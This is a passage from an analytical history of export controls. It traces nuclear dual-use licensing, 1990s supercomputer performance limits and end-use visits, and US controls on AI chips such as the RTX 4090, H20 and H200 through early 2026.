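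British officials had licensed Matrix Churchill's exports to Iraq as equipment for general engineering. Prosecutors later charged three of its executives with deceiving the government, but the trial collapsed in 1992 after a former minister, Alan Clark, admitted that officials had known the machines were likely to make weapons. The same can happen under any rule that depends on knowledge, because a government that tolerates a trade for diplomatic or commercial reasons weakens its own case against the people who carry it out.

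Consarc, a furnace maker in New Jersey, told the Commerce Department about an order from Iraq for high-temperature furnaces, supposedly for making artificial limbs. The same furnaces can melt and cast metals for nuclear weapons and missiles. The department let the order go ahead, but the White House stopped the shipment in July 1990, a few weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and IAEA inspectors found a large secret program to enrich uranium. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then given up as inefficient. Iraq had also been developing centrifuges, with European machines, materials and advice. The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear material for years without detecting any of this. The Iraqis had found that buying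 parts and production equipment was often easier than buying a finished item on the trigger list, a point Fitzpatrick makes in general terms.

### The dual-use list of 1992

In 1992 the NSG's members agreed on a common list of dual-use goods, which Britain had wanted in 1978. The list includes machine tools, furnaces, special steels and frequency changers. The entry for frequency changers used the range Britain had chosen, 600 to 2,000 hertz, and added conditions on power and frequency stability.

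The dual-use rules control machine tools less strictly than trigger-list goods such as centrifuge rotors. They do not require government assurances or full-scope safeguards, since it would make little sense to seek a foreign ministry's assurance for every lathe in a car factory. The exporter instead applies for a license and states the end use and the place of use. The licensing office considers whether that use is plausible, whether the buyer has any connection with a weapons program, and how likely the goods are to be diverted. It should refuse if the goods are for a nuclear explosive or for a plant outside safeguards, or if the risk of diversion is unacceptable.

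Members also tell one another when they refuse a license, and a government that receives an application for essentially the same sale is supposed to consult the government that refused before granting one. This would have helped in 1977, when Britain and West Germany each thought the sale was the other's responsibility. It still works only if the goods meet the technical description.

### "Know" and "is informed"

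In December 1990, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which covered goods that did not match the descriptions on export control lists. American rules already required a license for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they would go into a nuclear weapon or an unsafeguarded nuclear plant. The initiative extended this approach to chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the Commerce Department wrote it into the export regulations over the following year.

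A license requirement can arise in two ways. Under the "know" test, an exporter needs a license if it knows, in the export rules' broad sense of the word, that the goods are for one of the forbidden programs. Under the "is informed" test, it needs one if the government tells it so. Officials can write to a single company to say that a particular sale carries an unacceptable risk, and the company then has to apply for a license, whatever it believes about its customer.

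The two tests would have worked differently in the Emerson case. Harris thought that the inverters matched those at Capenhurst, and the customer's explanation was doubtful. That was probably enough to count as knowledge, so Emerson would have needed a license from the day it made the connection. A less observant manager might have believed the textile mill explanation and shipped the inverters. The "is informed" test does not depend on what a manager notices, so the British government could have written to Emerson when it became suspicious in late 1976 and stopped the first batch. Without that power, the government took nearly eight months after Harris's warning in March 1978 to bring a control into force, and the control had to apply to every buyer of such inverters in the world.

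A letter works only if the government learns of the sale before the goods leave, and in the Emerson case it learned from the manufacturer. The government also has to find the right company to write to, which is manageable when an inverter maker sells to an agent but much harder when the goods are already in a distributor's warehouse abroad.

American law still combines lists with catch-all rules (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The November 2026 data center rule applies the same approach to computing power.

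### The Entity List

Individual letters were unfair and left gaps in coverage. If the Commerce Department warned one American company about a foreign laboratory, that company lost the sale, and a competitor that had received no letter could lawfully make it. Exporters complained that the government knew which buyers it distrusted but expected them to guess. In February 1997 the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, began publishing names on the Entity List. The list legally extended the "is informed" test, because printing a name in the regulations informed every exporter at once.

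The first entries on the list were organizations that the United States linked to weapons of mass destruction or missiles, such as nuclear laboratories and the companies that worked for them. The list shifted much of the work of identifying suspect customers from exporters to the government. A sales clerk could check a customer's name against the published names without understanding centrifuges or assessing a textile mill in Pakistan.

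The list grew sharply after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That November the bureau added some 300 Indian and Pakistani organizations. They included nuclear and missile establishments, military bodies, state-owned companies and private firms, many of them subsidiaries of other listed organizations. Some had large civilian businesses, and American exporters objected to losing them as customers. The United States removed many of the names in 2001, when it had lifted most of its sanctions and wanted both countries' help after the September 11 attacks.

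These organizations were comparatively easy to list, because a state laboratory or an ordnance factory has a permanent site, a long history and a name that intelligence agencies already know. An exporter checking a list of Pakistani nuclear organizations would not have recognized the name of Weargate, the agent that ordered the second batch of inverters. This weakness in lists matters more now that BIS uses its list against companies that buy AI chips.

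## From 1990s supercomputers to the RTX 4090: performance limits and consumer products

A performance limit controls a machine by its speed, whereas the Entity List controls named buyers. An exporter can apply a performance limit from a data sheet, as with the frequency range that Britain set for inverters. The United States used such limits for computers in the 1990s, partly to hinder the design of nuclear weapons, and has used them for AI chips since 2022. In both cases the limits covered a consumer product: Apple's Power Mac G4 in 1999 and Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card in 2023.

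### Rating a supercomputer

American export rules of the 1990s rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a calculated peak rather than a speed measured on a real task. A 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds, and additional processors received slightly less than full credit. *Export Controls* (1999), one of several reports on these controls that Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), published under that title, cites manufacturers' estimates. A computer with one Pentium III Xeon chip rated 1,283 MTOPS and one with eight rated 8,983, about seven times as much.

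Weapons designers simulate nuclear explosions on fast computers to check or improve warheads without testing them. But a good simulation needs data from real tests, and a simple bomb needs very little computing. McLoughlin and Fergusson's report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), notes that scientists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. A 1998 Energy Department study, summarized in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), concluded that personal computers would be adequate for a new nuclear state's rudimentary weapons. Faster machines would help China most, especially if a treaty banned all testing. After their tests of May 1998, India and Pakistan could make better use of machines in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Unlike enriched uranium, a supercomputer is not necessary for building a uranium bomb, so the controls could at best slow the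 improvement of existing arsenals.

Until about 1990, a supercomputer was nearly as easy to control as a centrifuge plant. Only a few existed, American firms made almost all of them, and their performance was in the low hundreds of MTOPS. The United States and Japan, the two main manufacturing countries, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales to other countries. Then ordinary microprocessors caught up, and manufacturers began building fast computers out of many cheap chips.

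### The country tiers of 1996

President Clinton announced a looser system in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. It sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licenses.
- Tier 2, which included most of Latin America and Southeast Asia, needed a license for computers above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Military buyers and weapons programs needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS, and everyone else above 7,000.
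- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy practically nothing.

For a tier 3 sale of a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the seller had to decide whether the customer was civilian, a judgment the government had previously made itself. Computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

The new limits rested largely on a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already available worldwide and "uncontrollable", and that machines of 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. Its test for controllability included a machine's size and price, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether resellers handled them. The study estimated that tracking became difficult between 200 and several thousand units. Sales of Nvidia's cheaper data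 center products pass that range very quickly.

GAO criticized the study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and for not assessing what China or Russia could do with them. GAO also found little foreign competition. Subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. If computers above 2,000 MTOPS were hard to control in 1998, it was mostly because American companies sold them in large numbers through many intermediaries.

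### Computers for the Russian weapons laboratories

On January 13, 1997, Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, told a press conference that his ministry had bought five American supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) describes four of them as desk-side Silicon Graphics servers, worth $650,000 together, with a combined rating of just over 4,400 MTOPS. They went to the weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 in the autumn of 1996. The fifth was a $7 million IBM system, rated at 10,000 MTOPS, at another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. A European middleman reportedly arranged that sale.

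Silicon Graphics had not applied for a license. The laboratory had stated in writing that it would use the computers to model the spread of radioactive pollution in water, and the company had checked that the buyer was not on the government's list of denied parties. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that this check was required but not enough, because the law required the exporter to know its customer, and that the company should have called the department if it was unsure.

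The department would probably have recognized the story, because in 1996 other American companies had applied for licenses to sell computers to Russian weapons laboratories for modeling groundwater. The government did not approve those sales because the machines might end up in the weapons programs, a State Department spokesman said in remarks reproduced by the Acronym Institute. A list of refused buyers could have warned Silicon Graphics, but the Entity List did not begin until February 1997, a month after Mikhailov's announcement.

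Prosecutors won both cases. IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to selling 17 computers to Arzamas-16 and paid the maximum penalties of $8.5 million in criminal fines and $171,000 in civil fines, according to the Arms Control Association's *IBM Fined $8.67 Million for Supercomputer Sale* (1998). The fine was larger than the reported price of the system. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003, seven years after the sale, and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

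The United States at first demanded that Russia return the machines. After two years of negotiations, Russia instead moved 16 of the IBM computers to a new civilian computing center, which opened in 1999 in the same closed city.

A similar case in China ended better for the United States. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a computer to a military research institute in Changsha without a license. The computer was back in the United States by November.

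### Ten days' notice and a visit to every machine

Congress responded in the defense authorization act of November 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to visit every such computer after delivery, even if the sale had not needed a license.

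The notices worked fairly well. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), published two months before the November report, counted 938 notices in the first 13 months, or about 70 a month. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and required license applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, denied 6, and returned the other 79 without a decision, which blocked the sale unless the exporter applied again.

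The agencies had information about buyers that a computer salesman could not easily find. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, for example, objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications organizations because it thought the buyers had close ties to the military. Nine of the proposed sales that drew objections were to buyers that had already received American computers without a license. But exporters could easily get around an objection because of the 2,000-MTOPS limit, and some canceled their applications and shipped slower machines instead.

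The visits went less well. In the first year companies exported 390 computers that the law covered, and Commerce completed visits to 104 of them, or 27 percent. The results varied greatly by country:

| Country | Computers exported | Computers visited |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 |
| Other | 35 | 9 |
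| Total | 390 | 104 |

The figure for China resulted from Chinese limits on such visits and from American export rules, not from staff numbers. Until June 1998 the Chinese government refused the visits as a violation of its sovereignty, and 105 of the computers had arrived by then. The two governments then reached an arrangement, but it was not legally binding and in practice depended on a Chinese end-user certificate. Another 82 computers had arrived without a certificate because American rules did not yet require exporters to get one. Commerce considered it futile to ask to see any of these computers.

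In the other countries, Commerce visited roughly half the computers. Teams of two agents usually traveled for two or three weeks, and officials at American embassies did some of the checks. The department complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce could not name any other check it had dropped as a result, or say when the task would become impossible. But Commerce was right about the trend. GAO's November report found that the government cleared 4,092 such computers for export to tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Visiting that many at the first year's rate would have taken nearly 40 years.

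### What an inspector could establish

Commerce gave sensible instructions for a visit. The official was to record the computer's serial number, look for upgrades, ask who could use it remotely and why, and consider whether the building had more security than a commercial business would need. If the owner had resold the machine, the official was to get its new address.

All 104 completed visits were "favorable", meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with the declared use. Another check, still unfinished when Commerce reported to Congress, found that two computers sent to a distributor had apparently ended up with a military user. Visits could therefore detect that a computer had been moved, and the prospect of a visit may have discouraged some diversions.

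GAO reported in 1998 that a visit to an exported computer verified where the machine was but not how its owner used it. Simulating a warhead leaves no physical residue, and a scientist can stop the program before the inspector arrives.

A later review, GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), covered all dual-use goods, not only computers. It found that in fiscal years 2000 to 2002 Commerce checked 428 of the 7,680 licenses it had approved for 14 countries of concern, or about 6 percent. Agents carried out 104 of the checks at the importer's office instead of the user's, and rated 62 checks favorable without seeing the goods. Many users did not know the license conditions they had agreed to, and only 5 of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of them. The agents said computers were among the easier goods to check because their license conditions were simpler to assess than those for toxic chemicals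 or software.

Commerce objected that GAO expected too much of the visits. It argued that a check was valid for "one point in time" and helped officials judge the same buyer's later applications. That is a reasonable case for visiting a sample of machines, but a weaker one for the 1997 law, which required a visit to every machine because Congress wanted to know what had become of each one. By January 2002 about 700 visits were overdue, some to computers that were no longer fast enough to be on the control list.

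### How ordinary machines overtook the limits

The executive branch kept raising the limits. The following figures, mostly from McLoughlin and Fergusson, give the speed above which a civilian buyer in a country such as Russia or China needed a license. The first two predate the tier system and applied more generally.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
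| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. By 2004, new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. They would have needed an export license under the 1994 rules and might have needed one under the 1996 rules. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter aircraft, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

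The Power Mac G4 was the best-known product restricted by the old limits. Apple introduced it in 1999, and Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* recounts that Steve Jobs called it "so fast that it is classified as a supercomputer by the U.S. government". An Apple television advertisement showed tanks surrounding the computer and described Pentium PCs as harmless. Jobs also said that there were more than 50 countries to which Apple could not export the G4, a claim that Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats.

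This was an exaggeration. The 400-megahertz G4 was rated at 2,469 MTOPS, just above the limit of 2,000 and far below the civilian limit of 12,300. Apple could sell it to a design studio in Moscow if it gave ten days' notice and no agency objected. Apple needed a license only for military and weapons-related buyers in tier 3, and it could sell almost nothing to tier 4.

The administration had already announced in July 1999 that it would raise the 2,000 limit to 6,500, but under the 1997 act such a change could not take effect until six months after the president reported it to Congress. Meanwhile the act technically imposed an absurd requirement that an American official visit every Power Mac G4 exported to a tier 3 country. In October 1999 Congress tied the threshold for visits to the notice limit, so that both would rise together, and the new figure took effect early in 2000.

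After that, the government tried to stay ahead of the market. The Federal Register (2000) records a policy of reviewing the limits every six months. Officials asked manufacturers what they expected to sell soon and set the limit just above that level. In August 2000, for example, the administration expected an ordinary eight-processor computer of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and chose a limit of 28,000. The limit of 190,000 matched a popular server configuration with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

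The administration raised the limits because it thought it could no longer control these computers, not because they were harmless. The president's July 1999 report to Congress acknowledged that people used computers of every speed for significant military work.

Even a well-chosen limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could get around it by linking many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system "ineffective" for this reason. Builders had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, two and a half times the August 2000 limit. An Indian computer center on the Entity List was advertising its own clusters of workstations. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move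 data by hand. This was a real obstacle, but it was unlikely to stop a national weapons program.

GAO, CSIS and a Pentagon advisory board all recommended abandoning MTOPS. The measure depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and did not account for how quickly data moved between the processor and memory, so its ratings could differ from actual performance by a factor of two. Congress still kept the notices and visits, and in May 2003 the House rejected their repeal by 217 votes to 207. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, approved a new measure, expressed in trillions of operations per second.

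### Total processing performance

The controls on AI chips began in October 2022 and covered only chips that exceeded limits on both speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips. The revised rule of October 2023 dropped the test of link speed and took effect on November 17 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It applied a presumption of denial to license applications for exporting listed chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

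The revised rule measures speed by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A chip that is training or running an AI model mostly performs these operations. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Manufacturers usually count them separately in their data sheets too, so an exporter can multiply the advertised operations per second by the bit length. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The exporter must use the ordinary rate, not the doubled one that Nvidia also advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

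The RTX 4090 performs about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285, which is above the limit of 4,800. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

Multiplying by the bit length keeps the result from depending on which kind of operation the exporter picks. The A100, Nvidia's leading data center chip before the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 4,992 either way. The rule had to cover the A100, but the RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, has a higher TPP. Any limit on TPP alone that covered the A100 would therefore also cover the RTX 4090.

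The two products differ in ways that TPP does not measure. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 or 80 for the A100, and it lacks the fast direct links that let thousands of data center chips work on one model. TPP therefore has some of the same faults as MTOPS, which also measured theoretical peak performance.

### Performance density and the data center test

A limit on each chip gives designers a reason to make smaller chips and use more of them. If a company divided an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many.

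The rule therefore has a second test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with modern, three-dimensional transistors. An H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19. A chip with a quarter of the H100's area and a quarter of its TPP would have the same density. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. A less restrictive category covers certain chips with lower densities.

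On its own, the density test would have caught many ordinary gaming cards, because they use the same modern manufacturing as data center chips. BIS avoided this by exempting chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed" for data centers. The "designed or marketed" condition resembles the nuclear phrase "especially designed or prepared", since both depend on the maker's intent.

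The following examples use Nvidia's published specifications and show how the rule treated exports to China when it took effect.

| Chip | Market | TPP | Density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centers | 15,800 | 19 | License, normally refused |
| A100 | Data centers | 4,992 | 6.0 | License, normally refused |
| L4 | Data centers | 1,940 | 6.6 | License, normally refused |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | Advance notice, then possibly a license |
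| RTX 4070 Ti | Gaming | 2,570 | 8.7 | Exempt |

The L4, a data center card, needs an export license, while the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card with the same chip design, is faster but exempt. A valve modified for a centrifuge cascade is physically different from the standard version, but much of the difference between these two cards is in the circuit board, cooling and marketing. Buyers can put gaming cards in servers, although Nvidia's software license forbids this in most data centers.

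For gaming chips above 4,800, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. An exporter that wants to sell such a card to China notifies BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS tells it whether the sale can go ahead or needs a license. This is essentially the 1997 procedure with a longer wait. That procedure handled about 70 transactions a month in expensive computers. Notification is practical for gaming cards only if the manufacturer ships them in large consignments to a few distributors, and the notice then identifies the distributor but not the thousands of people who buy the cards in shops.

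BIS was also in more of a hurry than Congress had been. When some companies asked for more time to study new rules before they took effect, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The six-month wait in the 1997 law instead kept controls in place after ordinary computers had outgrown them.

### What happened to the gaming cards

Nvidia told investors in October 2023 that the new rule covered the RTX 4090, and the company did not use the notification exception to keep selling the card in China. Prices there rose sharply as dealers sold their remaining stock. Some workshops took the chips off gaming cards and mounted them on boards that fit AI servers, which supports BIS's view that the card had uses beyond gaming.

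At the end of December, Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market. It has 11 percent fewer processing cores than the original and a TPP of about 4,700. Because Nvidia sold it for gaming and its TPP was below 4,800, it needed neither a license nor a notice. Chinese gamers and small AI laboratories would hardly notice the difference. Nvidia's worldwide gaming revenue was about $2.9 billion in both the quarter before the rule took effect and the quarter after, so the rule did no visible damage to the business as a whole.

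Nvidia again made a less powerful version for China in the next generation. The RTX 5090, introduced in January 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700, while the Chinese RTX 5090 D has a TPP of 4,750. In April 2025 the US government began to restrict some chips for their memory and link speeds as well, and that August Nvidia released another Chinese version with less memory and lower memory bandwidth. By then the government was treating the best gaming cards much like data center chips, and Nvidia was designing a new model for China each time the limits changed.

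Outside the restricted countries, the cards are still ordinary consumer goods. A shop in Germany can sell an RTX 5090 for cash, and no agency will have a record of the buyer or the serial number. Without those records, officials could not begin an end-use check like those of the 1990s.

### Why a centrifuge limit lasts longer

Nuclear regulators have not had to keep raising their limits to match the market. The speed at which a centrifuge rotor separates uranium depends on physics and the strength of materials, and textile machinery does not become a thousand times faster in a decade. In 1992 the NSG could still use the frequency range that Britain had set for inverters in 1978. Officials have no similarly stable basis for a computer limit. A limit set where the danger begins soon covers personal computers, while one set above what shops sell releases machines that are still useful to weapons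 designers.

BIS has tried to avoid that choice with AI chips. It used 4,800 as its main threshold in both 2022 and 2023 and relied on the "designed or marketed" test to protect most consumer products. This approach has lasted longer than the limits of the 1990s did, partly because gaming cards are improving more slowly than personal computers did then. The RTX 5090's TPP is only about 27 percent higher than that of the RTX 4090, which came out more than two years earlier. The TPP of Nvidia's second-best gaming card rose from about 3,100 to 3,600 over the same generation. At that rate, the second-best card would cross 4,800 after two more generations, and BIS would then have to raise the limit or handle notices for a much more popular product.

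## Licensing the H20, the H200 and worldwide chip sales

A company that wants to export a chip above the limits usually has to apply to BIS, whose licensing officers also handle applications for firearms, fracking equipment and thousands of other goods. GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS processed 37,943 license applications in fiscal year 2023, 53 percent more than ten years earlier. The NRC's nuclear caseload is tiny by comparison. In calendar year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, compared with a statutory benchmark of 90 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

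The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated a longer average wait, 76 days, for its members' licenses in the first half of 2025, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg story in Transport Topics. Both averages can be right, because BIS counted every kind of good and every destination over the whole year, while the association counted only chip-industry exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The association's six months also included a pause in licensing that was in effect in March 2025. Its cases were unusual too, since a chip going to an ally needs a license only if it has a possible use in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist, according to a person familiar with BIS.

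BIS's average also leaves out pending applications. Two people told Bloomberg that the number of licenses processed fell by roughly 25 percent in 2025, while the person familiar with BIS said applications fell by 15 percent. If both figures are right, the backlog probably grew. That person partly blamed the 43-day government shutdown late in the year. But the average had already risen from 38 days in fiscal 2023 to 60 in 2024, so much of the slowdown came before the shutdown and the change of administration.

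### Staff and budget

BIS's licensing arm had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024. Applications per position rose from about 114 in 2013 to about 174 in 2023, and the same staff also write the export rules and classify goods. Congress meanwhile doubled BIS's funding to about $190 million, a 52 percent increase after inflation. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American communications networks and connected cars from foreign suppliers, and most of the others went to enforcement. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

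By early 2026, BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19 percent, according to the Bloomberg story. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for chip licenses had left. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, to about $235 million, but set most of the increase aside for hundreds of enforcement jobs. More agents can catch more smugglers, but they do less to help licensing officers find out who owns a Chinese server company.

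Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, which his predecessors rarely did. BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day. The person familiar with BIS acknowledged the tighter control but denied that it had caused a backlog.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications, but GAO found that they often lacked BIS's information about the buyer. BIS writes reports on the reliability of foreign companies and keeps them on a classified website that few outside reviewers can open. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report existed. Reviewers sometimes recommended denying an application just to trigger the formal dispute process, in which BIS shares more of its information. The Defense Department also found licenses from which BIS had removed conditions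 that the agencies had agreed on. BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or did not apply. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendations on both problems.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. BIS could not have examined every sale in a market of that size, so it exempted most orders and limited the quantity of much of the rest.

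The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those places almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusals. For most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil, BIS set limits in TPP, the measure it already used for single chips. BIS added up the TPP of all the chips in an order, so the limits are easy to convert into a number of H100s.

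| Provision for the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Licensed sales to one country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One approved national operator in one country, by the end of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the country's cap. The Biden administration expected most orders to be this small, especially those from universities and hospitals. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and security.

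The third route was approval of the buyer. BIS has long had a program for "validated end users", foreign sites that can receive specified goods without a license for each shipment, and it opened the program to data centers in 2024. The Diffusion Rule split these approvals into two kinds. A company from the United States or a close partner could apply for "universal" status, which let it build in many countries under a single approval. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company from the middle group could apply for "national" status, which had the separate limit shown in the table. Companies with either status had to meet security standards and report to BIS.

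In Poland, for example, a university could have bought 200 H100s without a license. A Polish cloud company that wanted 5,000 would have needed one, and the purchase would have used a tenth of the country's cap. Microsoft, with universal status, could have built a much larger data center near Warsaw without its chips counting toward the cap.

The limits were based on the idea that training a leading AI model takes a great many chips in one place, so a hospital with a few hundred H100s could not rival OpenAI. With caps on quantity, BIS would not have needed to establish what each customer intended to do, which is very hard to judge for a chip that runs any model. The caps would also have limited how many chips could leak from a country with weak enforcement.

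### Why BIS never enforced it

National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) notes that the American technology industry had warned against the rule before it appeared. Nvidia argued that the caps would slow sales without making the United States safer and would push customers toward other suppliers. Governments in the middle group objected to their treatment. The European Union was an especially awkward case because the rule put Germany and Poland in different groups, although goods move freely between them in the single market.

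The warning about foreign competitors was weaker in 2025 than it sounded. The most obvious alternative was Huawei, and Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of which would go to customers in China. The complaint about paperwork was stronger, because somebody would have had to keep a running total for well over a hundred countries, and BIS had no more licensing staff than in 2013.

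The small-order exemption was an obvious target for smugglers. An order at the limit of 1,700 H100s would have cost more than $40 million, at about $25,000 per chip. Ten front companies that each stayed just below the limit could have bought nearly 17,000 chips a year in one country, and none of those chips would have counted toward the cap. An exporter that recognized the scheme would have had to refuse the orders, but each order would have looked normal by itself.

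The rule took effect on publication, but companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the new requirements and promised a replacement. The caps therefore never limited a sale, and nobody knows whether BIS could have administered them.

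The administration instead negotiated one at a time with the governments of large buyers. BIS reports that its agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia allow both countries to invest in advanced American chips under security conditions, though the license terms are confidential. Negotiation suits a few large projects in the Gulf, but it does nothing about a reseller elsewhere with a few thousand chips. By the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department had withdrawn its latest draft of a general replacement. The rule it issued that November was narrower and added five countries.

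### The H20

For China, BIS still had to decide product by product. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the October 2023 limits. Its TPP of about 2,370 is 15 percent of the H100's and just under 2,400, the level at which a chip of its density needed a license. But its memory is faster, at 4 terabytes per second compared with the H100's 3.35. When a company runs a finished model for its users, the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so the H20 was much more useful for this work than one would expect from its TPP.

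In April 2025 the government informed Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China. The government was using its "is informed" power, which it lacked in the Emerson case, and the power worked immediately because only one company sold the product. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it could no longer use.

BIS lists the restriction among its achievements for 2025, but the administration soon softened it. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses, and in August President Trump said that the United States would receive 15 percent of the revenue. BIS began issuing the licenses that month. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and they later kept it out, on the grounds that local firms should buy Chinese chips, according to *Regulations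 and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some experts thought China was bargaining for better chips. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

An importing government rarely refuses nuclear equipment that its own industry wants. But China refused the H20 because it was trying to build up its own chipmakers, and this limited sales more than the American license did.

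### The H200 rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has roughly six times the computing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips still need a license, but BIS now considers applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. The H200's TPP is about 15,800. The TPP of AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, is about 20,900 by AMD's published specifications, so BIS seems to have set the limit to fit products that the two companies were already selling. The TPP limit is more than four times the 4,800 at which controls on AI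 chips normally begin.

Applicants have to meet several conditions, which differ a good deal in how easily BIS can check them.

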